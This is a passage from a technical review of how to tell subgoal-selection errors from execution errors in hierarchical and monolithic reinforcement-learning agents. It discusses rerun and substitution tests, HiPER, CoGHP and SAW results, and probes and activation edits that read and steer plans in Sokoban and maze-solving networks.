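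The disagreement comes from different ideas of a correct run, according to In and colleagues. For example, one analyst may expect an agent to search the web before writing any code, while another accepts code first. This explanation is plausible, but the numbers alone don't show that every attribution is defensible. An annotator who marked a step that nobody else did may have had a stricter standard or made a mistake. The researchers also didn't correct the marked steps and rerun the tasks to see which corrections helped.

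The study scored language models on how well they ranked the steps by how many annotators had marked them. One of the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44 out of 1 on hand-built teams and 0.79 on automatically built ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking. In and colleagues conclude that language models had seemed bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. The new scores don't fully establish that, because a ranking can earn credit without putting the most important step first.

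### One log, two readings

Some disagreements disappear once the reviewers state their standards. Others turn on what the agent would have done next, and a rerun can settle those. In this log from the key-and-door task, the episode lasts 40 moves and each subgoal has a limit of 15:

| Moves | State at the start | Subgoal | What the worker did | Why it stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
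| 1–8 | No key, door shut | Key | Walked to the key | Reached | Holds the right key |
| 9–23 | Right key in hand, door shut | Door | Entered the alcove and pushed against the wall | Step limit | Still in the alcove |
| 24–27 | In the alcove, door shut | Second key | Walked to the second key | Reached | Holds both keys |
| 28–40 | Both keys in hand, door shut | Door | Left the alcove and walked towards the door | Episode ended | Two squares short of the door |

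One reviewer blames the worker because "door" was the right subgoal on move 9, and a competent worker would have had plenty of time to reach the door and the exit. Le and colleagues' procedure would also assign the failure to the worker, because the worker's error is the first fault in the log.

The other reviewer blames the manager. At the start of move 24, the door was 11 moves away and the exit 5 moves beyond it. The agent had 17 moves left and needed 16, so it could still have finished if the manager had set "door" again. The trip to the second key used up the time.

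The first reviewer replies that the worker was stuck. With "door" as its subgoal, it would have kept pushing against the wall, and it started moving again only because the manager gave it a different subgoal. On this view, the second key did the agent no harm.

To decide between them, an investigator can restore the exact state at the start of move 24, including anything the worker stores in memory, and replace "second key" with "door". The worker is unchanged and still has 17 moves left. If the agent or the environment behaves randomly, the investigator should repeat this perhaps 20 times, and run the original subgoal the same number of times as a control.

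If the agent now usually reaches the exit but seldom does in the control runs, the second reviewer is right that the manager's choice lost an episode the agent could still have won. The worker's earlier miss still counts as an execution error, because without that delay the detour would have been harmless. If the agent stays against the wall, the first reviewer is right, and retraining the manager to choose "door" on move 24 would not have saved this episode.

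## Single networks that still state their subgoals

An investigator can rerun an episode with "door" in place of "second key" even if the manager and worker aren't separate networks. In some recent agents, a single network outputs a subgoal and then an action that depends on it, so the investigator can read the subgoal and overwrite it before the network produces the action. The difficulty is that choosing the subgoal and choosing the action now share weights, and often inputs.

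### Naming a subtask, then acting

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a model that controls household robots. The robot gets a general instruction, such as "put away the dishes". The model writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces a short run of movements. The two steps are

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) · π(a | o, ℓ̂)

where o is what the robot observes (camera images and the position of its joints), ℓ is the instruction, ℓ̂ is the subtask and a is the movements. The first factor does the manager's job and the second does the worker's. The instruction doesn't appear in the second factor, so it can affect the movements only through the subtask.

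The model learns to choose subtasks and to carry them out largely from different data. Recordings of other robots mostly help it carry out subtasks. Web data and recordings of people talking a robot through a chore step by step help it choose them. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training came from mobile robots doing household tasks, yet the finished model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. Telling a selection error from an execution error is still useful because it suggests which kind of data to collect.

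### A chain of subgoals

Choi, Lee and Seo (2026), in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, built an agent called CoGHP, which outputs several subgoals before each action. It starts with the farthest subgoal and works back towards the agent, and each output becomes an input to the next. With two subgoals, z₂ (far) and z₁ (near), the steps are

π(z₂, z₁, a | s, g) = π(z₂ | s, g) · π(z₁ | s, g, z₂) · π(a | s, g, z₁, z₂)

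where s is the state and g is the final goal. For a four-legged robot in a giant maze, the subgoals were 50 and 100 steps ahead. The agent succeeded 78% of the time there, compared with 71% when it generated the nearer subgoal first.

CoGHP learns from recordings with one value function, much as HIQL does.

The subgoals are lists of numbers, so Choi and colleagues trained a decoder to turn them into positions on the map. The nearest subgoal was consistently somewhere the robot could go, but the farthest was sometimes inside a wall. That alone isn't enough to show a selection error, because the robot never has to reach the farthest subgoal. It matters only if it leads to a bad nearest subgoal or a bad action.

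### Learning signals for both levels

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to carry out tasks in text environments. On each turn, the model outputs a decision to keep or switch its subgoal, the subgoal in words, and an action. If it keeps the subgoal, it copies the old one. As in option-critic, both levels learn from the task's reward, with no reward for reaching a subgoal, so the subgoals get their meaning mainly from what the model already knew about language.

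HiPER calculates a separate learning signal for each of the three decisions, using two value estimates. V_high(s) is the expected return when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal in state s, and V_low(s, o) is the expected return while it pursues subgoal o. For an action at time t,

δ_low(t) = r(t) + γ·V_next − V_low(s(t), o)

A_low(t) = Σ (γλ)^(i−t) · δ_low(i), summed from i = t to the last step of the subgoal

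Here V_next is V_low(s(t+1), o) while the subgoal continues. On the subgoal's last step, V_next is V_high(s(t+1)), because the agent is about to choose its next subgoal. The constant λ, which Peng and colleagues set to 0.95, reduces the influence of later steps.

For the choice of a subgoal, the whole stretch of n steps counts as one step:

δ_high(k) = R(k) + γⁿ·V_high(state at the next choice) − V_high(state at this choice)

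A_high(k) = δ_high(k) + γⁿλ·A_high(k+1)

R(k) is the discounted reward the agent collects during stretch k. The signal for keeping or switching is

A_switch(t) = (q − β) · (V_high(s) − V_low(s, old subgoal))

where q is 1 if the agent switched and 0 if it kept the subgoal, and β is the probability it had given to switching.

Suppose the key-and-door agent holds the right key. It chooses "door" 80% of the time, after which it finishes with probability 0.7, and "second key" 20% of the time, after which it finishes with probability 0.2. V_high is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. With γ and λ both set to 1, two stretches that end before the exit would give these signals:

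| What happened | Chance of finishing afterwards | δ_high for the choice | A_low for the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "second key" and fetched it efficiently | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
| Chose "door" and wandered into the alcove | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 | 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 |

In the first row, only the choice gets a penalty. In the second, the choice gets one too, although "door" was right. The high-level signal is therefore a poor guide to blame in a single episode. Over many episodes, "door" earns an average signal of +0.1 because it leads to an average of 0.7. The signal also applies the present-worker standard, since "door" would earn a negative average if the agent seldom reached the door.

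If the agent is already pursuing "second key" in that state and β is 0.25, switching gives 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 and keeping it gives −0.25 × 0.4 = −0.1.

These signals depend on the value estimates. If V_low wrongly put "second key" at 0.5, the first action of the efficient trip would earn −0.3, and training would discourage competent movements. Peng and colleagues prove that the signals are right on average if the value estimates are exact and λ is 1, but these conditions hold only approximately in practice.

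They tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and GiGPO, which compares actions that the agent took from the same state in different attempts. The success rates, in percent, are averages over three training runs with small language models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters:

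| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2 | 82.8 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 97.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 |

Some of the gain comes from making the model state a subgoal. When the smaller model used HiPER's output format but was trained with PPO, it scored 81.3% on ALFWorld, compared with 68.2% for PPO without the format. The same format raised GiGPO's score to 91.1%, but GRPO's score fell slightly.

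The learning signals may not account for all of the remaining gain either. HiPER also slightly penalizes the agent each time it keeps its subgoal, which stops it from holding one subgoal for the whole episode. (Harb and colleagues had the opposite problem with option-critic, so they penalized switching.) Without the penalty, HiPER's success on ALFWorld was 76.6%, lower than PPO's with the same format. Peng and colleagues give no measure of variation for that figure, so the gap with PPO may be noise, but the penalty clearly matters a lot.

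### Overwriting the subgoal

A substitution test on a single network works like this:

1. Restore the state in which the network made the doubtful choice.
2. Let it output its subgoal, and replace that subgoal with a better one.
3. Let it produce the action from there, as if the replacement were its own output.
4. Keep the replacement in force until the agent reaches it or runs out of time, then let the network choose again.
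5. Repeat the run with the original subgoal as a control.

If the agent now succeeds much more often, the original subgoal was probably a selection error. If it still fails, the possible reasons are the same as in a two-part agent.

With HiPER, the investigator also has to change the decision from "keep" to "switch", or the output will contradict itself. The next prompt includes the current subgoal, so the replacement carries over until the model drops it. If the model is free to drop it, the experiment tests whether one correction is enough for the episode to succeed. To test execution alone, the investigator needs to force the model to keep the replacement.

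With CoGHP, the replacement has to be a code, which the investigator can get by encoding a real state. The network should handle such codes well, because in training it received codes of real states in those positions instead of its own predictions. Training without them cut success in the giant maze from 78% to 18%. Replacing the far subgoal also changes the near one and the action, since the network generates both afterwards. If the investigator replaces only the near subgoal, the action depends on both the new near subgoal and the old far one, which still points somewhere else.

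π0.5 is the easiest of the three to test because its subtasks are ordinary phrases. A person watching the robot could supply them, and could change "put the plate in the sink" to "pick up the plate" if the robot dropped it. That would avoid the weakness of the robot hand's oracle, which kept to a fixed sequence after the tool had moved.

### When the action bypasses the subgoal

HIQL's worker receives only the state and the subgoal. Choi and colleagues consider this a weakness because the worker will pursue even a bad subgoal, but the same restriction makes a selection error easy to trace. CoGHP's action also depends on the final goal, so the agent can still move in the right direction when the network outputs a bad subgoal.

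Training does little to prevent the network from ignoring the subgoals. The subgoals and the final goal all come from the same recorded route, so the recorded action usually leads towards all of them. The network can often predict that action from the final goal alone, and in those cases ignoring the subgoals does not make its predictions worse.

HiPER has a similar loophole. In its formula, the action depends on the state and the subgoal, but the prompt also contains the overall task and recent history. A model given the task "clean a cup and put it in the cabinet" may go to the sink regardless of the subgoal it has just written. In π0.5, the instruction cannot bypass the subgoal in this way, but the camera images can. If the robot is holding a dirty plate over a sink, the images alone may determine its next movement.

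The shuffle check from two-part agents works here too: hold the observation fixed, overwrite only the subgoal, and measure the change in the action. In a single network it needs a companion measurement, in which the investigator changes the final goal and holds the subgoals fixed. Here are some hypothetical results, on the scale where 0 means identical action probabilities and 1 means no overlap:

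| Change the subgoals only | Change the final goal only | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | The subgoals control the action |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | The action bypasses the subgoals |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | Both matter, so a bad subgoal may be only part of the cause |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | The state determines the action, or the test goals call for the same move |

ALFWorld lists the allowed actions on each turn, so an investigator could calculate the probability of each action under both subgoals. For a robot, it would be enough to measure the distance between the movements it makes under the two subgoals.

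Choi and colleagues ran a related test, in which they added random noise to the subgoals while the agent was running. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Task | HIQL | HIQL with noise | CoGHP | CoGHP with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 65 | 33 | 78 | 73 |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 2 | 1 | 54 | 53 |

They conclude that CoGHP is more robust to errors in its subgoals, probably because the action draws on the whole sequence. This robustness may make errors harder to trace. If disturbing a subgoal hardly affects success, the subgoal may hardly affect the action, and a bad subgoal in the log may not explain a failure. The test measured success and not actions, so it doesn't show how much the subgoal affects the action. The two agents also encode subgoals differently, so the same noise may disturb one more than the other.

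A version of CoGHP that generated no subgoals performed poorly in the mazes, which is evidence that the subgoals affect the network's actions there. But learning to predict subgoals could improve the network's shared weights even if its actions didn't depend on the subgoals. In that case the stated subgoal would be like the plans that language-model agents declare and don't follow.

### Repairs that affect both jobs

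An engineer who finds a selection error in a two-part agent can freeze the worker and retrain the manager. Training a single network to choose better subgoals also changes the weights that produce its actions.

CoGHP's results suggest that success can be sensitive to how much weight training gives to subgoals. Its training adds a subgoal loss to an action loss, and Choi and colleagues varied the weight on the subgoal loss. In the giant maze, success was 79% with a weight of 0.02, 66% with 0.1 and 2% with 1. They don't separate the effect on subgoals from the effect on actions, so either could have caused the drop. With two cubes and a single subgoal, the weight made almost no difference.

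Using one network for both subgoals and actions can also improve performance. Giving CoGHP a separate network for its actions, while keeping the same subgoal generator, reduced success from 78% to 56% in the giant maze and from 54% to 3% with two cubes. If the separate network received only the subgoals, some of that drop could be due to the missing final goal.

To find out whether a repair has affected execution, the engineer can run the old and new versions with the same overwritten subgoals. Suppose these are the success rates, in percent:

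| | Own subgoals | Supplied subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 40 | 90 |
| After the repair | 60 | 70 |

The training has damaged the agent's ability to carry out subgoals, since it does 20 points worse when they are supplied. The repair still looks like a success because the agent has improved by 20 points without supplied subgoals.

If the subgoals are in words, the engineer can avoid the problem by keeping the versions of the network from before and after retraining. The new version writes the subgoal and the old one reads it and acts, so the two serve as manager and worker. Running all four pairings of old and new also shows whether writing subgoals and acting on them have come to depend on each other. This is harder with CoGHP because retraining may change how the network encodes subgoals, and the old version then couldn't read the new version's subgoals.

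π0.5 offers partial protection because it processes movements with a separate set of weights, the "action expert". An engineer could freeze those weights while retraining the rest. But the action expert works from what the shared part of the network makes of the images and the subtask, so its inputs could still change.

### Flattening the hierarchy

In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, Zhou and Kao (2025) train a network that outputs only actions. They first asked why HIQL does so well. Better exploration explained most of HIRO's advantage, but it can't explain HIQL's, because HIQL learns from recordings and doesn't explore.

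A first attempt at training a flat policy used a manager's subgoals only to score the recorded actions. In a large maze, this policy succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 90% for HIQL and 16% for an ordinary flat policy. The gap with HIQL seemed to come from the training examples. HIQL's worker trains on goals that the recording reached a few steps later, and the recorded actions are usually good ways to reach them. Those actions are seldom as good for reaching a subgoal that the manager has generated.

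On this view, HIQL's main trick happens when it runs. It needs an action for a distant goal, so it picks a nearby subgoal and borrows the action that its worker would take towards that. Zhou and Kao move the borrowing into training. Their method, SAW, first trains a "subpolicy" on nearby goals, then trains a flat policy to maximize the average of

e^(αA(s,a,g)) · log π(a | s, g) − e^(βA(s,w,g)) · KL( π(· | s, g) ‖ π_sub(· | s, w) )

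The first term imitates recorded actions that made progress towards the goal g. In the second term, w is a waypoint that the recording reached some steps later, and KL measures how far the flat policy's action probabilities are from the subpolicy's. The weight e^(βA(s,w,g)) is large if w is on a good route to g. When given the goal g, the flat policy therefore learns to choose the actions that the subpolicy would choose to reach good waypoints. After training, it runs without the subpolicy or any waypoints.

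Choi and colleagues compared all these designs, together with Ahn and colleagues' OTA. These are success rates, in percent, averaged over eight training runs:

| Task | HIQL (two modules) | OTA (two modules, better values) | CoGHP (one network, stated subgoals) | SAW (one network, no subgoals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, giant maze | 46 | 72 | 79 | 68 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 91 | 92 | 90 | 90 |
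| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 65 | 77 | 78 | 73 |
| One cube, noisy data | 41 | 33 | 97 | 77 |
| Two cubes, noisy data | 2 | 4 | 54 | 19 |
| Mixed-object scene | 38 | 20 | 78 | 63 |

An agent evidently doesn't need separate modules to do well on these tasks, and SAW beats HIQL on most of them without any subgoals. But flattening isn't always better. With a humanoid robot in a giant maze, Zhou and Kao report 35% for SAW and 12% for HIQL, while OTA, which kept the hierarchy but corrected its value estimates, reached 92%. SAW could adopt better value estimates too, since it works with any method of learning them.

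The design behind SAW's scores also makes its errors harder to diagnose. Suppose the robot is at a junction, the goal is to the right, and the recordings contain one waypoint on each side. The value function gives the right-hand waypoint an advantage of 1 and the left-hand one −1. With probability 0.9, the subpolicy heads for the waypoint it is given. With β = 1, and leaving out the first term, the flat policy would learn to turn right about 84% of the time.

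Suppose the value function swaps the values of the two waypoints. The flat policy learns to turn left 84% of the time. In a hierarchy, this would be a selection error, and the log would show the left-hand waypoint. If instead the values are right but the subpolicy confuses the two directions, it turns left when it should head for the right-hand waypoint, and the flat policy again learns to turn left 84% of the time. The two faults need different repairs, but they produce the same policy, so no test of that policy at the junction could distinguish them.

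The selection error now occurs during training, so an investigator has to look for it there. If the developers kept the value function and the subpolicy, the investigator can check whether the values rank waypoints correctly and whether the subpolicy reaches the waypoints it is given. Flattening doesn't remove faults in the values. When Zhou and Kao trained on camera images of the giant maze, the value function did not stabilize for either method, and HIQL succeeded 6% of the time and SAW 10%.

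The investigator can also give the flat policy a nearby waypoint as its goal. A well-trained policy should act much the same towards a distant goal as towards a waypoint on the way there, a property called planning invariance. If the robot turns right for the waypoint but left for the goal beyond it, the policy can evidently make the turn but has learned the wrong direction for the distant goal. This is close to a selection error, although a flat policy doesn't select subgoals. The policy might have learned from badly ranked waypoints, or it might have failed to fit good ones.

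## Networks with no stated subgoal: what carries over

SAW's flat policy still takes a goal as an input, so an investigator can move the goal closer and see what changes. Many monolithic networks take only an observation and output a move. If such a network steers the key-and-door agent into the alcove, the investigator has no subgoal to read or overwrite.

Someone who applies the results from hierarchical agents to these networks could be claiming that the failure rates carry over, that the diagnostic method does, or that the network itself contains separate steps for choosing a subgoal and carrying it out. Each claim needs different evidence.

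### Rates, methods and parts

Bad subgoals caused most of HIQL's failures in several mazes, and a monolithic network in the same mazes might also fail mostly by heading for the wrong place. To support that, researchers would have to train both kinds of agent on the same tasks, sort the failures by a rule that doesn't depend on having modules, and show that the proportions agree across many tasks. Similar success rates wouldn't be enough, because if two agents each fail 40 tasks out of 100, one might head for the wrong place in 30 of those failures and the other in only 10.

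One reason to doubt this claim is that the rates didn't carry over between tasks even within a single design. On the button puzzles, HIQL's worker was the module that usually failed. Hierarchies also have faults that a monolithic network can't have, such as a subgoal encoding that leaves out the direction.

The diagnostic method carries over more easily. Whatever the agent's internal structure, an investigator can restore a state, change one thing and rerun the episode. Suppose a monolithic network fetches the useless second key. The investigator restores the state just before the detour, deletes the second key from the layout, and runs the episode 20 times, along with control runs that leave the key in place. If the network now usually goes to the door and leaves, it was able to finish from that state and the second key caused the detour. This test requires a simulator that allows such edits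 and a stated standard for success.

However, a test like this only shows which situations the network can handle. It doesn't show that one part of the network picked the second key and another part moved the agent there, so an engineer can't use it to decide which weights to retrain. That decision is only possible if separable parts of the network choose subgoals and carry them out, which is the hardest of the three claims to establish.

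### Evidence for an internal boundary

Four findings together would make a good case that a network has such a boundary:

1. An investigator can read a subgoal from the network's activations.
2. Changing that subgoal redirects the agent's behaviour.
3. The agent is still locally competent after the change.
4. All of this holds in unfamiliar conditions.

Investigators usually read a subgoal with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from the network's activations. A probe can be accurate even if the network has no subgoals. If every training layout has one key, the next subgoal is "key" until the agent holds the key and "door" until the door is open, so a probe could get every case right by reading the inventory and the state of the door. The investigator should therefore train a second probe on the raw observation. If it is just as accurate, the first probe's accuracy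 is not evidence that the network represents subgoals.

Even a probe that beats this baseline may be detecting information the network never uses. To check, the investigator edits the activations until the probe's output changes from "second key" to "door". If the network uses this information, the agent should then go to the door more often than it does after a random edit of the same size.

The third finding rules out a trivial way to pass that test. Forcing the output "left" at every step would reliably redirect the agent, but the investigator would be choosing its moves. An edited subgoal should set only the destination and leave the network to find its way around the walls. Suppose the agent reaches the door 90% of the time when it heads there without an edit. If it succeeds 85% of the time after an edit to "door", its skills are largely intact. If it succeeds only 30% of the time, the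 edit either damaged those skills or did not fully change the subgoal.

Unfamiliar conditions matter because many of the failures worth diagnosing happen in them. A probe trained to detect "door" in layouts with one key might be detecting something else when there are two keys.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. It can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a network design for it called DRC, which has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each move. DRC learns by model-free reinforcement learning, so it has no built-in model of the game or planning module. Each layer keeps the layout of the board and has 32 channels, each storing one number per square.

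In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square, so it had 160 parameters and little capacity to work out a plan by itself.

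These probes did far better than probes given the raw observation. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the observation-based probes considerably but barely helped these. This suggests that the network had already combined information from around the board and stored the result at each square.

To test whether the network used this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They edited the activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to point the agent, or a box, towards the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. These are the success rates, in percent, with edits of similar size from untrained probes as a control:

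| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random edits worked about 30% of the time in five of the six cases, so the 56.2% success rate for boxes in the first layer is much less impressive than it looks. The other results are strong. They are also some evidence of the agent's competence, because the edit specified only the first step of the long route and the agent still had to finish the level.

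However, each set of 200 levels came from reflecting and rotating 25 handmade ones. With only two routes available, blocking one largely forces the network onto the other. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. They edited the network at ordinary steps of the game and counted how often its next move changed as intended. They also probed for which box the agent will move next and which target it will fill next, two quantities that look more like a manager's output.

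The F1 score in this table combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that were right with the share of true cases it found, and 100 is perfect. The "best case" column counts an edit as successful if any of the alternative directions worked without getting a box stuck in an obvious way.

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Successful edits, average (%) | Successful edits, best case (%) |
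|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of agent's steps | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The "next box" row shows why a probe's predictions alone can't establish what the agent acts on. The probe predicted the next box about as well as it predicted the agent's steps, but changing its answer rarely changed what the agent did.

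Only edits to the planned box pushes had a strong effect, and even that didn't last. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the network usually worked out a better plan and followed it. They suggest that some edits failed because each changed only one square and left the old plan in place on the rest of the board.

### Reading the plan without a probe

In a follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the same network without a trained probe and found that 59 of them directly encode future moves. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away.

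They tested these labels by setting a channel's stored value to zero before each step, so that the channel could respond to the current observation but couldn't carry over a plan from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also zeroed a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the proportion by 41.3%.

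Direct edits to the channels changed the agent's next move this often:

| What the edit changed | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the whole board | 99.7 |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Planned box moves | 86.3 |
| Planned agent moves | 53.2 |

The comparable figures for the earlier probes were 82.5% for box moves and 20.7% for agent moves. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The gap is small for box moves but large for agent moves. An investigator relying on the probe would have concluded that the network's plan for the agent hardly mattered.

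### Is a planned route a subgoal?

The next-action channels have the highest scores in that table, but they are the least like subgoals. They feed almost directly into the output, so editing them is close to forcing the move. A high success rate for an edit therefore can't show that the edited quantity is a subgoal.

The planned routes are harder to classify. A subgoal, such as reaching a door, normally leaves the worker to work out how to achieve it. A planned box route already gives the direction of every push, so the agent has only one way to carry it out while pushing a box. In that sense, the network has stored the execution in advance. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the quantities that would leave more to work out, the next box and the next target, but these edits had little effect.

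The later study, however, found a rough division of labour. The network copies the planned box moves into the channels for the agent's moves, which also compute the agent's path to the box. It then extracts the next action from those channels. To push a box right, for example, the agent must first get to the box's left-hand side, and the box plan doesn't specify how. The box plan works somewhat like a subgoal for that walk. The boundary would then fall between moving boxes and moving the agent. A designer who thought in terms of "fill this target next" would have put it elsewhere.

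The network also has an identifiable way of choosing between routes, in which channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square until only one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between two of these directions, both routes stayed active. They also loaded two unfinished routes into the network, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. It seems to select whichever route is completed first, which is usually but not always the shorter. Since the agent loses 0.1 reward per step, choosing the 13-square route is a selection error by an ordinary standard, and its cause is in a known part of the network.

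Nobody has found how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, and Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain it. This is the choice that a manager would most obviously make. The 2024 study also describes a level in which the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target. In a hierarchical agent, an investigator could see the occupied target in the log and overwrite it, but with this network they would probably have to redraw the box's whole route.

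The training labels for these probes also make it harder to assign blame, because a probe for future moves learns from what the agent went on to do. If a key-and-door network often heads for the door but gets stuck in the alcove, those runs are labeled "alcove". The probe then learns to predict "alcove", and the failure would look like a bad choice of destination. A manager's log doesn't have this bias, because it records the command before the outcome is known. A partial remedy is to train the probe only on runs in which the agent completed the task, then apply it to the failures. The investigator would still have to check that the probe's outputs mean the same thing in failed runs.

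### A failure traced to the plan

In one case from the Sokoban work, researchers found the cause of a failure inside the network and repaired it. DRC trained on 10 × 10 levels, and its output layer accepts only that size. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output layer with a small probe that reads the next action, so they could run the rest of the network on larger boards. The network solved zig-zag levels up to 15 × 15. On larger ones, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the complete route, no matter how much extra time it had to compute.

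The path channels showed why the network fails on large levels. It builds a route forwards from the box and backwards from the target, but on a large board the activations fade after 10 to 15 squares, before the two ends can meet. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the stored plan by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 and a different kind of level up to 40 × 40.

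This resembles repairing a manager, because the network could already push boxes and improved once it could hold a longer route. The evidence is less conclusive than replacing a module would be, since the same weights also carry other information and the researchers chose levels that suited the test. A larger multiplier made the network unstable, and its plan got stuck in a loop. But the repair worked in conditions the network had never trained on, where an investigator would most want a diagnosis to hold.

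Bush and colleagues also decoded the agent's plans in unfamiliar levels, including ones with extra boxes or with walls that appeared partway through, and the plans adapted to the changes. These are individual examples, so they show that the network can adapt its plan but not how reliably it does so. In levels the agent normally fails, the researchers edited the plan to steer it towards the best solution, and the edits influenced the agent's behaviour as expected. Editing the plan this way is the nearest equivalent here to giving a worker an oracle's subgoals.

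### Moving the target in a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with a more recognizable target. It is one of the agents Langosco and colleagues trained, and it is rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 area in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

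The network's choice between the cheese and the corner can be partly predicted from distances in the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two separated at some junction, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from the junction to the cheese, correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

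Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network mark where the cheese is. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. The network's preferred move at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% is the control, and it shows that the swap disturbs the network a little even when the encoded position stays the same.

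They then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a position they chose. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Unlike the Sokoban edits, this edit specified only a destination, and the network still had to find the route, so it comes closer to overwriting a subgoal.

The edits gave only partial control. Mini and colleagues scored each edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the moves on the direct path to the chosen square. With the cheese removed from 13 × 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 for an edit to one channel and 0.695 for an edit to all eleven. At 0.695 per move, the agent would complete a ten-move path without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time (0.695¹⁰), though it would arrive more often because it can recover from wrong moves. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were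 harder to target. Moving the real cheese worked better than the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

These channels also may not hold a subgoal. They mark where the cheese is, whereas a manager's output specifies where the agent should go. The agent sometimes didn't go to the edited position, just as it sometimes doesn't go to real cheese. The edit may therefore work like moving the cheese in the agent's view, with the choice between cheese and corner made elsewhere in the network.

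Another experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues calculated a "cheese vector", the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, and a similar vector for the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding the corner vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. If the network stored one current target, strengthening or weakening either option should probably have changed the agent's choice. The results fit better with several separate influences on each move.

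In a failed run, an investigator could use these edits to show that the network can walk to a particular square, but not to determine whether it had selected the corner as a subgoal.

### Controllers added to a sequence model

The Sokoban and maze networks learned from rewards. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) starts instead with networks that learned to predict the next action in recordings of other agents. Those agents had to visit coloured squares in a set order, either by moving on a 7 × 7 grid or by controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings weren't labelled with what the agents were trying to reach.

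Each recorded task had three subgoals. In the grid, a subgoal was a fixed pair of colours to visit in order, and for the robot it was a single colour. The test tasks had six subgoals in the grid and four for the robot, and no subgoal followed one that it had followed in training. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the parts still work in new combinations.

In the grid, a linear probe could read which subgoal the recorded agent was pursuing, with more confidence as the network received more of its moves. Kobayashi and colleagues then froze the network and trained one controller for each subgoal. A controller changes the activations e at one layer by

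e ← e + U·e

where U is a matrix learned for that subgoal. When the researchers switched on the right controllers in the right order, the networks achieved a high success rate on the longer tasks. This works like an oracle manager. The researchers supplied every choice of subgoal, and the success rate shows that the controlled network could carry them out in new sequences.

The best layer for reading a subgoal differed from the best layer for changing it. The probe worked well from the middle of the network to the end, but controllers worked best near the middle. This is some evidence against the possibility that a trained controller could contain the navigation skill itself, because then its position shouldn't matter much. A controller near the middle seems to rely on the later layers to turn a destination into moves.

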